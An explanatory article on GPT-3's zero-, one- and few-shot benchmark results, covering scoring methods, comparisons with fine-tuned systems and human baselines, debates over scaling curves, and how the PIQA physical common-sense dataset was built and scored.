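# GPT-3's few-shot performance without fine-tuning, and its shortfalls on physical common sense and adversarial entailment

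## What GPT-3 is and how a model is tested without fine-tuning

GPT-3 is a language model that the AI company OpenAI presented in 2020. It has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what a neural network computes, about ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it by putting a few solved examples of a task into its input, followed by an unsolved one, which the model answered without further training. On some benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers), GPT-3 matched or beat systems trained specifically for the task. It failed on others, scoring close to guessing on much of ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, using questions people wrote to fool a language model. GPT-3 set a record on PIQA, a test of everyday physics,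 but its makers still counted that subject among its weak points.

### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. After "The soup boiled over, so she turned down the", most of the probability should go to "heat" and almost none to "piano". Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which an algorithm goes through a very large body of text and slightly adjusts the model's parameters after each passage so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. This produces a program that continues text, and no one has to label the data because the text already contains the correct next token.

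Before 2020, researchers usually fine-tuned a pretrained model before testing it, which means they trained it further on labelled examples of one task. *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical case, with questions that each offer two solutions to a practical problem. The researchers fed the problem into a pretrained network with each solution separately, and added a small new layer that turned each result into a score. They then trained the model on more than 16,000 questions to score the correct solution higher. They also had to search over learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of passes through the data, because some combinations left a model performing at about chance.

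Brown and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task. Training on far fewer worked badly. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) gave people brief instructions and 20 examples for each of nine language tasks, then trained BERT, a widely used model Google released in 2018, on similarly little data. They concluded that classifying sentences from so few labels was still a challenge for neural networks.

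Another objection to fine-tuning, besides its cost, is that a large model trained on a narrow dataset can pick up accidental regularities in it. A high benchmark score may then exaggerate the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Brown and colleagues also pointed out that people can usually do a new language task reasonably well after one sentence of instruction or a couple of examples.

### The eight models

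OpenAI trained eight models of the same design to see how performance changes with size. They have 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. "GPT-3" on its own means the largest. All eight are transformers, the type of network behind most modern language models, and closely follow the design of OpenAI's earlier GPT-2.

Each model was trained on 300 billion tokens. Filtered pages from the web archive Common Crawl made up 60% of the mix, a second collection of web pages 22%, two collections of books 8% each and English-language Wikipedia 3%. The team drew more heavily, relative to their size, on the sources it rated higher in quality, so training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the Common Crawl text.

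Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, calculated as roughly six operations per parameter per token, times 174.6 billion parameters, times 300 billion tokens. That is about 74 times as many as for RoBERTa-Large, the 355-million-parameter Facebook model whose fine-tuned version held the PIQA record before GPT-3.

GPT-3 can process at most 2,048 tokens at once, or very roughly 1,500 English words. In every test, the prompt (the text that a user supplies for the model to continue) and the answer together had to fit within this limit, called the context window.

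### Zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot tests

In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains the question and usually a plain-language instruction, but no solved examples. A one-shot test adds one solved example, called a demonstration. A few-shot test adds several, and their number is written K. The model's parameters, or weights, stay fixed in all three tests. Brown and colleagues call this way of doing a task in-context learning. They leave open whether the model learns anything new from the demonstrations or only matches the prompt to a kind of task in its training text.

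For each test question, the team drew K examples at random from the task's training set, separated them with one or two line breaks, and put the question at the end without its answer. Questions in the same test therefore usually came with different examples, which made the overall score depend less on any single draw. However, two tasks in SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language-understanding tasks, used the same randomly drawn examples for every question, and a few benchmarks had no training set, so their examples came from elsewhere in their data.

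The number of demonstrations, K, was typically between 10 and 100. More demonstrations usually helped, but not always. Where a benchmark has both a development set (labelled questions for tuning a method) and a test set, the team tried a few values of K on the development set and used the best one on the test set. Brown and colleagues list a K of 10 for RACE, a reading exam with long passages, 100 for the short science questions of OpenBookQA, 32 for SuperGLUE, and 50 for both PIQA and ANLI. The ANLI figure seems too high for the 2,048-token context window. Passages in ANLI's first round run from 250 to 600 characters, and at about four characters per token, fifty of even the shortest would not fit. The prompts presumably contained fewer demonstrations.

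So "without fine-tuning" does not mean without labels. The demonstrations carry labels, and so do the development questions on which the team chose K.

### Physical common sense and entailment

Physical common sense is everyday knowledge of how objects and materials behave and what one can do with them. One PIQA question asks whether to make an outdoor pillow by blowing into a tin can and tying it with a rubber band, or by doing the same with a trash bag. Anyone who has handled both objects would pick the bag. Bisk and colleagues expected such questions to be hard for models that learn from text alone, because people seldom write down what everybody knows.

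In an entailment test, also called natural language inference, the task is to judge how a statement (the hypothesis) relates to a short text (the premise). In *Adversarial NLI*, the paper that introduced ANLI, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) explained the three possible labels to their annotators as meaning that, given the premise, the hypothesis is definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither. In one item, the premise describes the owner and location of a casino hotel near the Las Vegas Strip, and the hypothesis calls the casino budget-friendly. The right label is "neither", because the premise doesn't mention prices.

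To test GPT-3, the team turned both tasks into text for the model to continue. A PIQA prompt ends with the goal, and the two solutions are the possible continuations. An ANLI prompt gives the premise, then the hypothesis as a question ending in "True, False, or Neither?", and those three words are the possible continuations.

### Choosing an answer by its probability

The team used likelihood scoring for multiple-choice questions. They computed the probability GPT-3 assigned to each option as a continuation of the prompt and counted the highest-scoring option as its answer, so the model did not have to write anything.

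The model gives a probability for the option's first token after the prompt, then for the second token after the prompt plus the first, and so on to the end. The product of these numbers is the probability of the whole option. Since products of many small numbers are awkward, one adds logarithms instead:

log P(option | prompt) = log P(token 1 | prompt) + log P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + … + log P(token n | prompt, tokens 1 to n − 1)

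Every logarithm is negative or zero, so each extra token can only lower the total, which puts long options at a disadvantage. For most tasks, Brown and colleagues therefore divided the total by n, the number of tokens, and compared the averages.

On three benchmarks, ARC (school science exams), OpenBookQA and RACE, they used a ratio instead:

P(completion | context) / P(completion | answer context)

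The answer context is a generic string, "Answer: " or "A: ". The ratio measures how much more probable an option is after the question than after this string alone. The team chose this ratio because it raised scores on the development sets of those three benchmarks.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) explain in *Surface Form Competition* why a correction of this kind makes sense. A language model divides its probability among all possible wordings, including those that are not among the answer options. When asked what a person should use to submerge himself in water, a model may put most of its probability on "Bathtub". If the listed answer is "Whirlpool bath", that correct but rare phrase can receive a lower probability than a wrong option that uses more common words.

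The choice of formula can decide the answer, as an invented example shows. Suppose the question is how to carry soup across the street, and each word counts as one token. Option A, "Use a sieve", has log-probabilities of −1.0, −0.8 and −5.4. Option B, "Use a pot with a tight lid", has −1.0, −0.8, −2.2, −1.9, −0.7, −2.6 and −0.4. For the ratio, suppose options A and B have total log-probabilities of −9.0 and −14.1 after the bare string "Answer: ".

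| Score (all figures invented) | A: "Use a sieve" | B: "Use a pot with a tight lid" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −7.2 | −9.6 | A |
| Average per token | −2.40 | −1.37 | B |
| Log of the ratio | −7.2 + 9.0 = 1.8 | −9.6 + 14.1 = 4.5 | B |

The sieve has the higher raw total because it is short. The difference of 2.4 in natural logarithms makes it about eleven times as probable as the pot. Averaging shows that the word "sieve" itself is a very improbable continuation. The ratio gives the same result as averaging, since the question multiplies the probability of option A by about 6 and option B by about 90.

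Averaging has its own bias, which favours options padded with predictable words. If the wrong option is lengthened to "Use a sieve with a handle on it" and the five added words are easy to predict, at −0.5 each, its total falls to −9.7, but its average over eight tokens rises to −1.21, and the wrong option wins again. This bias matters less on PIQA than the example suggests, because the two solutions differ by only a word or two in roughly 60% of questions. It hardly matters on ANLI, where the options are single words. Later experiments on prompts examined how much the scoring rule affected GPT-3's results.

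### Chance, the best fine-tuned system and people

A bare percentage means little, and the literature on GPT-3 sets its scores against three yardsticks.

Chance level, the accuracy expected from random guessing, is 50% on PIQA and 33% on ANLI, whose test sets contain the three labels in equal numbers. A score slightly above chance may be noise. Brown and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points for the development set of ANLI's third round, so a score of 35% there would be hard to distinguish from guessing.

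The next comparison is with the best fine-tuned system at the time, which had far more labeled examples than GPT-3. ANLI's training set has 162,865 examples, and the strongest systems in the paper by Nie and colleagues also trained on older entailment datasets. On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 had 32 demonstrations per task, or 256 in all, against 125,000 training examples for a fine-tuned BERT and 630,000 for an improved version. GPT-3 had the advantage in size and computing, with almost 500 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-Large. A win for GPT-3 is therefore evidence that scale can substitute for labels, but it does not show that prompting beats fine-tuning in a model of a given size. Brown and colleagues left fine-tuning GPT-3 to future work.

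Some comparisons also involve different questions, with GPT-3's score on a development set compared to another model's score on the test set. Some benchmarks keep their test answers private on a server, and GPT-3 was often too large to run there. The team submitted few-shot results for SuperGLUE, PIQA and the trivia test TriviaQA, and used development sets for the other benchmarks with private test sets.

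The human score is probably the least precise of the standards used for comparison. PIQA's 94.9% comes from a majority vote on development questions, among annotators who had first scored at least 90% on a qualifying task. For most of SuperGLUE, according to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers practised on 30 examples per task, and only those at or above the median went on. Five of them then voted on each of 100 test questions, which for one task was 3% of the test set. If five people are each right 85% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 97% of the time, whereas GPT-3's score is based on a single answer per question.

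Other conditions lower human scores. Tedeschi and colleagues found pay as low as $3.60 an hour on one SuperGLUE task. They also found wrong or ambiguous answer keys, which penalise a careful reader but not a system that has learned the dataset's patterns. The net direction of these errors is unknown and surely varies from test to test. A gap of two or three points between a model and "human performance" is therefore weak evidence of anything, though a gap of thirty is hard to explain by the testing conditions alone.

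Brown and colleagues thought the one-shot setting, or sometimes the zero-shot one, was the fairest comparison with people, because crowdworkers often receive one example with their instructions. Nangia and Bowman gave their annotators 20 examples, which is closer to a few-shot prompt. Those annotators averaged 87.1 on the nine tasks of GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, when the best fine-tuned system scored 83.9.

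*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving people and AI systems the same instructions, few-shot examples, answer format and tools, but this is not yet common practice. Many benchmarks have no human score at all. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that 146 papers present one and 305 do not. Even when there is a human score, reports often omit the conditions under which people were tested. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmark reports for models that handle both images and text. Of these, 49 give a human baseline, and only one states how long people had to answer.

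## The 2020 benchmark results as a whole

In 2020 GPT-3 beat the best earlier result on the language test LAMBADA by 18 points, but on another test, DROP, it scored less than half as much as the leading system. The table gives the main scores that Brown and colleagues reported, leaving out PIQA and the separate entailment tests. Figures are percentages of correct answers, except those marked F1, a measure that gives partial credit for words shared with a reference answer. All the earlier results except the one on LAMBADA come from fine-tuned systems.

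| Test | Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Predict the last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| StoryCloze | Pick the ending of a short story | 83.2 | 84.7 | 87.7 | 91.8 |
| HellaSwag | Pick the ending of a story or set of instructions | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 85.6 |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
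| WebQuestions | Answer factual questions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Natural Questions | Answer questions about details in Wikipedia | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| Winograd | Decide which noun a pronoun refers to | 88.3 | 89.7 | 88.6 | 90.1 |
| WinoGrande | The same, with harder items | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 | 84.6 |
| ARC (Easy) | Answer school science questions | 68.8 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 92.0 |
| ARC (Challenge) | The same, with harder items | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 | 78.5 |
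| OpenBookQA | Answer short science questions | 57.6 | 58.8 | 65.4 | 87.2 |
| CoQA (F1) | Answer a series of questions about a passage | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | Find the answer in a passage, if there is one | 59.5 | 65.4 | 69.8 | 93.0 |
| QuAC (F1) | Answer a student's questions about a passage | 41.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| RACE (high school) | Answer reading exam questions | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |
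| DROP (F1) | Answer questions that require counting or sums | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| SuperGLUE | Eight language-understanding tasks | 58.2 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 89.0 |

The zero-shot and one-shot SuperGLUE averages come from the development set, while the few-shot average comes from the test set. The few-shot average on the development set was 73.2.

### Scores against the best earlier systems

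GPT-3's record on LAMBADA was partly due to the format of the prompt. A LAMBADA passage does not indicate that exactly one word is missing, so a language model also assigns probability to longer continuations. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises, with an arrow before the missing word. GPT-3's accuracy was ten points higher than in the zero-shot test when the prompt included 15 solved exercises, but almost four points lower when it included only one. In the smallest of the eight models, the new format cut accuracy from 42.7% to 22.0%.

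GPT-3 answered TriviaQA questions without looking anything up, while the previous record holder was fine-tuned on the task and could search an index of 21 million documents. Even without demonstrations, GPT-3 beat the 60.5% scored by the best fine-tuned system without a search tool. It did less well on Natural Questions, where Brown and colleagues suspected that the fine-grained Wikipedia knowledge required was at the limit of what the model could store.

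HellaSwag and WinoGrande both consist of items selected because earlier models got them wrong. GPT-3 came within seven points of the best fine-tuned system on each. People score 95.6% on HellaSwag and 94.0% on WinoGrande, both 16 points above GPT-3.

GPT-3's scores varied most on reading comprehension. It came within three points of the human baseline on CoQA, a conversational test with free-form answers. On QuAC, also a conversational test, it fell 13 points short of a baseline built on ELMo, a much smaller network from 2018. It scored 46.8% on the high school part of RACE, where guessing among four options would score 25%. On DROP it beat the fine-tuned BERT baseline but was more than 50 points behind the leading systems, some of which combined a neural network with a symbolic calculator.

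GPT-3's SuperGLUE average of 71.8 is slightly above the 69.0 of a fine-tuned BERT-Large and far below the record of 89.0. GPT-3 beat BERT-Large on four of the eight tasks. On COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, it scored 92.0%, second only to a fine-tuned model with 11 billion parameters. But it scored at chance level on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

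GPT-3 translated better into English than out of it. The usual measure of translation quality is BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with a human translation. GPT-3 scored 39.5 from Romanian into English, against a record of 39.9, but only 21.0 from English into Romanian, against 38.5. English made up 93% of its training text by word count. The team also suspected that the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, hurt translation out of English, because they had reused it from GPT-2 and OpenAI had built it for almost entirely English text.

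### What the demonstrations added

Demonstrations nearly tripled GPT-3's score on WebQuestions, from 14.4% to 41.5%. On TriviaQA, another test of factual recall, they added only seven points. Brown and colleagues suggested that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike the training text. If so, some of the gain came from showing the model what an acceptable answer looks like.

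GPT-3's zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot scores on Winograd differed by less than 1.5 points and did not rise steadily with more demonstrations. Demonstrations brought small and inconsistent gains on PIQA and ARC. On both parts of ARC, the score was lower with fifty demonstrations than with one.

In *GPT-3*, a post written just after the paper came out, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) objected that the paper showed little learning over the course of a prompt. The SuperGLUE score rises with the first demonstration and then stays nearly flat. The development-set averages support this, since the first demonstration adds 10.7 points and the next 31 together add 4.3.

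Even the 10.7-point gain from the first demonstration overstates how much the model improved. Every model size scored exactly 0% on WiC in the zero-shot test, presumably because of the format of the answers, since random guessing would score 50%. With one demonstration, GPT-3 reached 48.6%. Going from an invalid result to guessing adds 6.1 points to the eight-task average, more than half of the gain.

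### Arithmetic and scrambled words

Most benchmarks can't show whether a model learned from the prompt or recalled similar text, so Brown and colleagues made up tasks whose exact items were unlikely to occur in the training data. Ten were arithmetic tasks, each with 2,000 random problems written as questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?" Only the exact answer counted. Five others used 10,000 common words with their letters rearranged, reversed or separated by stray characters. The few-shot prompts had 50 solved examples for the arithmetic tasks and 100 for the word tasks.

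| Task (% correct) | 1.3 billion, few-shot | 6.7 billion, few-shot | 13 billion, few-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | GPT-3, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 4.5 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Three-digit addition | 0.6 | 0.9 | 8.4 | 80.4 | 34.2 |
| Four-digit addition | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 2.9 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 29.2 | 19.8 |
| Removing inserted symbols (s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n) | 4.2 | 11.0 | 27.3 | 67.2 | 8.3 |
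| Restoring rotated letters (lyinevitab) | 14.5 | 21.9 | 27.7 | 37.9 | 3.7 |
| Anagrams, two letters fixed at each end | 9.9 | 18.9 | 25.6 | 39.7 | 8.9 |
| Anagrams, one letter fixed at each end | 3.1 | 5.5 | 8.4 | 15.1 | 2.3 |
| Reversed words (stcejbo) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the sums, the team searched the training text for the three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The search covered only two ways of writing each problem, so it would have missed a printed table or a sum with its terms swapped. When GPT-3 got a problem wrong, it had often failed to carry a 1, which one would expect from a flawed calculation rather than a memorised answer.

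No model managed to reverse a word, which is easy for a person who can see it. GPT-3 receives tokens that average about 0.7 of a word rather than individual letters, which makes its results on words with inserted symbols or rotated letters more surprising. GPT-3 rarely solved either of these tasks without demonstrations. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that it learned them from the prompt, though they could not be certain that such puzzles were absent from the training text.

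Nostalgebraist doubted that arithmetic was a good test of learning from examples. A model that has picked up ordinary addition from its training text shouldn't need 50 solved sums to know what "plus" means, and the fiftieth seems unlikely to add anything to the first 49. The examples would matter if the model could infer the rules of an arbitrary formal system from them, but that would be a remarkable ability for a language model, and nostalgebraist doubted that the team meant to claim it. Some commenters under the post accepted that the model had this ability and took the results as evidence of general reasoning.

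The scores don't settle whether GPT-3 learned from the examples or mainly used them to identify the task. On three-digit addition it got 34.2% with no examples, 65.5% with one and 80.4% with fifty. Most of the gain came from the first example, as one would expect if it mainly identified the task and the form of the answer, but the other 49 still added 15 points. Nostalgebraist proposed testing the model on invented arithmetic, which the 2020 paper does not do. The symbols would have non-standard meanings, so prior knowledge of real sums would not help.

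Brown and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on 374 analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. It scored 65.2% few-shot, compared with an average of 57% among applicants and 20% for guessing. In a smaller trial, they gave it definitions of made-up words and asked it to use each word in a sentence. Given "Burringo", defined as a car with very fast acceleration, it wrote about a Burringo in the garage that "my father drives to work every day". Nostalgebraist found these results more remarkable than most of the benchmark scores and wondered why the team had tried only a handful of cases.

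### The average over 42 benchmarks

The best-known summary of these results, a graph near the start of the paper, plots average accuracy on 42 benchmarks against model size. Accuracy rises with size in the zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot settings, and fastest in the few-shot setting. Brown and colleagues concluded that larger models are better at in-context learning, but warned that the graph should not be "seen as a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself".

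The graph does not list its 42 benchmarks, but they are presumably the 41 rows in the appendix scored by accuracy and the one scored by exact match. Their few-shot average is 43.6% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 57.4% for GPT-3, a gain of 13.8 points. Fifteen of the 42 are the arithmetic and word-scrambling tasks, which account for almost three quarters of the gain. The average over the other 27 rises by only 5.8 points, from 59.2% to 65.0%.

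The fifteen synthetic tasks also provide most of the evidence that larger models learn better in context. Across all 42 rows, few-shot testing beats zero-shot by 9.3 points at 13 billion parameters and by 14.7 at 175 billion. Without the synthetic tasks, the gap grows from 7.6 to 9.1 points. The claim that demonstrations become more useful as models grow therefore has strong support on the synthetic tasks but much weaker support on the established benchmarks.

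A raw average also mixes tests with different chance levels. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a later reanalysis of the scores, corrects for this with the formula

normalised score = (accuracy − chance) / (maximum − chance)

After adjusting for guessing, GPT-3 did better on TriviaQA than on WinoGrande, although its raw scores were 71.2% and 77.7% respectively. WinoGrande has two options per question, so guessing gets 50% and the normalised score is (77.7 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 55%. Guessing gets practically nothing on TriviaQA, so that score stays at about 71%. The reanalysis also averages over eleven categories of task instead of single tests, so the ten kinds of arithmetic problem don't count as ten separate results.

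### The dispute over the curves

The paper reported scores for eight model sizes, and readers soon disagreed about how the scores would change with larger models. In the discussion under the post, nostalgebraist argued that on many tasks the few-shot scores had mostly leveled off by 175 billion parameters, well below those of fine-tuned systems. These tasks included OpenBookQA, PIQA, ANLI, WiC, at least five of the six reading comprehension tests, and two SuperGLUE tasks, MultiRC and ReCoRD. On other tasks, such as BoolQ, a SuperGLUE test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the scores jumped around too much to show a trend.

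One commenter saw thresholds in the same graphs. Arithmetic performance was nearly flat up to 6.7 billion parameters and then rose sharply, BoolQ performance stalled and then jumped at the largest size, and the commenter found similar patterns in symbol removal, SQuAD 2.0 and several entailment tests. On this reading, a flat curve might mean only that a model was still too small. Nostalgebraist looked at the graphs again and attributed most of these jumps to noise.

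If the curves were flattening, a larger model with the same kind of prompt would gain little and remain below fine-tuned systems, and the apparent jumps would shrink on closer inspection. If performance improved sharply past certain model sizes, the jumps would be too large to be noise, and some of the flat curves would rise steeply in larger models.

The eight models are unevenly spaced in size, which makes the curves easy to misread. Each model usually has about twice as many parameters as the one before, but the last step, from 13 to 175 billion, is a factor of 13.5. Even steady progress would therefore look like a jump at the end of a list of their scores. A fairer comparison is between the gain from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, a tenfold increase, and the gain from the last step, adjusted to a tenfold increase.

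| Test (few-shot) | Points gained, 1.3 to 13 billion | Points gained per tenfold increase, 13 to 175 billion | Points below the best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 16.4 | 7.1 | 6.3 |
| WinoGrande | 10.9 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 10.2 | 4.1 | 21.8 |
| ARC (Easy) | 10.0 | 0.9 | 21.9 |
| QuAC | 6.7 | 3.0 | 30.1 |
| RACE (high school) | 3.7 | 1.5 | 43.2 |
| DROP | 6.7 | 3.7 | 52.6 |
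| BoolQ | 6.1 | 6.5 | 14.6 |
| MultiRC (F1) | 3.9 | 4.9 | 12.8 |
| Three-digit addition | 7.9 | 63.8 | – |
| Removing inserted symbols | 23.1 | 35.3 | – |

Nostalgebraist's interpretation fits the reading comprehension and science tests well. Progress slowed on all of them, and at the last rate of improvement, GPT-3 would have needed about 29 more tenfold increases in size to reach the fine-tuned record on RACE. Progress also slowed on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, but one more tenfold increase would have roughly closed the gap. MultiRC doesn't belong on the list of flat curves because its gains became slightly larger. ReCoRD had stopped rising, but at about 90%, where there was little left to gain. Another reader pointed out that a score with a maximum of 100% has to level off eventually, and that some of the flat curves were already near human performance.

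On BoolQ, GPT-3 gained about as much per tenfold increase in parameters as the smaller models had, so the apparent jump mostly disappears in this comparison. SQuAD 2.0 also offers little support for a threshold. Its score rose from 44.9 to 58.7 at 1.3 billion parameters, fell at the next size and had nearly levelled off by the largest model.

Arithmetic and symbol removal are different. With 2,000 problems per task, the standard error of an arithmetic score is at most about 1.1 points, too small to explain a rise from 8.4% to 80.4%. But some of these abilities appeared in smaller models. Relative to the growth in model size, few-shot scores rose most steeply in two-digit addition, from 11.9% to 55.5% as the model roughly doubled from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters.

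*Predictions for GPT-N*, a post that sorts the same curves by shape, calls the growth in arithmetic exponential, and a commenter insists that there is no sudden jump. A single exponential fits the figures poorly. Accuracy on three-digit addition rose about ninefold when the model doubled in size to 13 billion parameters, then tenfold between 13 billion and 175 billion. The scoring rule makes the rise look more abrupt, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. If each answer had three digits and the model got each one right or wrong independently, its accuracy per digit would be about 21%, 44% and 93% at the three largest sizes, which is still a steep rise but less steep than in the raw scores.

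The appendix cannot rule out that the tests that were still flat would improve at larger model sizes, since a curve that will rise later looks the same beforehand as one that never will. The team also varied only model size. All eight models were trained on the same amount of text and tested with much the same prompts, and a change in either might have altered a flat curve. *Predictions for GPT-N* estimated that about half of the tested skills would gain little from scale, but cautioned that eight measurements per curve leave a large uncertainty. Later back-tests in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* support that caution, as training compute predicted average scores moderately well and individual task scores less well.

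In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist stood by most of the criticism, including that matching BERT was underwhelming for a model of this size. But nostalgebraist withdrew the remark that the GPT-3 paper was about the least interesting transformer paper imaginable in 2020, reasoning that it is valuable to know what happens at such a scale even if the answer is "nothing especially novel". Nostalgebraist also admitted having taken the few-shot tests for a demonstration of what the model contained, without realising that OpenAI meant prompting as a practical way to use it.

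## Physical common sense: the PIQA scores and the question about cheese in the fridge

GPT-3 answered 82.8% of PIQA's test questions correctly, a record in 2020. Brown and colleagues, who reported the score, also wrote that GPT-3 seemed to have special difficulty with everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. The score is stronger evidence because it is based on thousands of questions, while they didn't state how many questions their remark was based on. Both may be right, depending on what PIQA questions require a model to do.

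### The making of PIQA

Bisk and colleagues first asked crowdworkers to name tasks and suitable tools without a starting point. Most people thought of forks and knives or hammers and drills, and rarely of the shower curtains and sidewalk chalk they might also have at home. The team then gave each worker a link to a page on instructables.com, a website where people post instructions for everything from cooking to car repair. The worker glanced at the page and wrote down two tasks it brought to mind. Each task needed a goal, a solution that works and a "trick", a similar solution that fails, preferably for a subtle reason. The team told workers to avoid obvious tricks, such as replacing cooking oil with motor oil.

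Other workers checked the questions, and the team dropped those with low agreement. This also removed some correct questions that required expert knowledge, such as woodworking terms. A button in the interface highlighted the words that differed between the two solutions, which made the workers considerably faster and more accurate.

One of the resulting questions asks how to separate egg white from the yolk with a water bottle. In both solutions, you press the bottle against the yolk. In the correct one, you squeeze the bottle first and then release it, which creates suction and lifts the yolk, while in the wrong one you keep pushing. Choosing between them requires knowing that a squeezed bottle draws something in as it springs back and that pushing does the opposite.

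Another question is about how to apply sealant to wood. Both solutions use a brush, but in one you "brush on" the sealant until the wood is saturated, and in the other you "drip on" the sealant. Choosing between them takes some knowledge of what a brush does with a liquid and how a coating should cover a surface. In other questions, both solutions could work, and the right one is more convenient. For example, buying digital clocks is an easier way to set all the clocks in a house than having someone stand at a solar clock and shout out the time.

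People who write deliberately wrong answers can leave traces in the wording, and such traces had inflated models' scores on earlier entailment datasets. Bisk and colleagues therefore filtered the questions with an algorithm called AFLite. They fine-tuned BERT-Large on 5,000 questions and used it to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers. AFLite then trained many simple classifiers on random subsets of these lists and discarded the questions whose answers the classifiers could predict too easily. This method didn't require anyone to know the give-away patterns in advance. In the final training set, correct and incorrect solutions both average 21.3 words and share at least 85% of their vocabulary.

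This kind of filter removes the patterns that BERT can pick up, but it may leave others that a different model could use. GPT-3 did not yet exist when the team built PIQA, so the dataset is not adversarial for GPT-3 in the same sense as it is for BERT.

### Fine-tuned baselines and RoBERTa's errors

BERT-Large did worst of the three models that Bisk and colleagues fine-tuned, as one would expect. It scored 66.8% on the test set, against 69.2% for OpenAI's original GPT, which has about a third as many parameters, and 77.1% for RoBERTa-Large. On the development set, where people scored 94.9%, RoBERTa reached 79.2%, 15.7 points behind them. (A later section takes up doubts about the human score.)

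Many pairs of solutions differ by a single word, so the team could calculate RoBERTa's accuracy for each such word. It was 90% for "spoon", 75% for "water" and 66% for "freeze", but little better than chance for "before", "after", "top", "bottom" and "cold".

About 300 training questions depend on the word "water", so lack of practice doesn't explain the result for it. Bisk and colleagues suggest that water is harder because it has so many uses and possible substitutes. A trick answer may replace it with milk or alcohol, often with disastrous results, and each swap fails for a different reason. Trick answers usually replace a spoon with a fork, knife or toothpick, which fail because they are sharp or have prongs.

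These percentages probably rest on few questions. The development set has 1,838, about a ninth as many as the training set. If "water" is equally common in both, its 75% comes from some 34 questions and has a standard error of about 7 points, too large to distinguish it from RoBERTa's overall score. The results near 50% are better evidence of a weakness, especially as several of the words are alike, describing order in time or position in space.

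Bisk and colleagues observe that when RoBERTa answered correctly, the answer was a typical one that might have appeared in its training text, while unusual uses of common objects misled it. It correctly chose paper liners to protect a non-stick muffin pan. But when asked how to remove strawberry stems with a straw, it chose to push the straw in from the top, where the stem is, instead of from the bottom. For the feet of a coaster, it chose a board held on with zip ties instead of slices of glue stick.

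### GPT-3's scores by model size

The table gives the percentage of PIQA development questions each of OpenAI's eight models answered correctly, according to the appendix to Brown and colleagues' paper.

| Parameters | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Few-shot minus zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 64.6 | 64.3 | 64.3 | −0.3 |
| 350 million | 70.2 | 69.3 | 69.4 | −0.8 |
| 760 million | 72.9 | 71.8 | 72.0 | −0.9 |
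| 1.3 billion | 75.1 | 74.4 | 74.3 | −0.8 |
| 2.7 billion | 75.6 | 74.3 | 75.4 | −0.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 78.0 | 76.3 | 77.8 | −0.2 |
| 13 billion | 78.5 | 77.8 | 79.9 | +1.4 |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 81.0 | 80.5 | 82.3 | +1.3 |

The 82.8% is GPT-3's few-shot score on the test server. The paper's main results table lists the zero-shot score as 80.5%, but the text and appendix give 81.0%. The table's figure is presumably a copying error, since 80.5% is also the one-shot score. The difference amounts to nine questions.

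The paper also gives two figures for the previous record, 79.4% in the main text and 77.1% in the appendix. The lower one is RoBERTa's test score from the original PIQA paper. GPT-3 beat both in all three settings, though its zero-shot score was only 1.6 points above the higher figure. Brown and colleagues marked all their PIQA results with an asterisk because of possible overlap with the training text, which a later section examines.

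Demonstrations made almost no difference. One lowered the score at every model size, and fifty lowered it in the six smallest models. These changes are small, and with 1,838 questions each score has a standard error of about one point. Fifty demonstrations of average length come to roughly 1,450 words, which nearly fills GPT-3's context window, so the team could hardly have added more.

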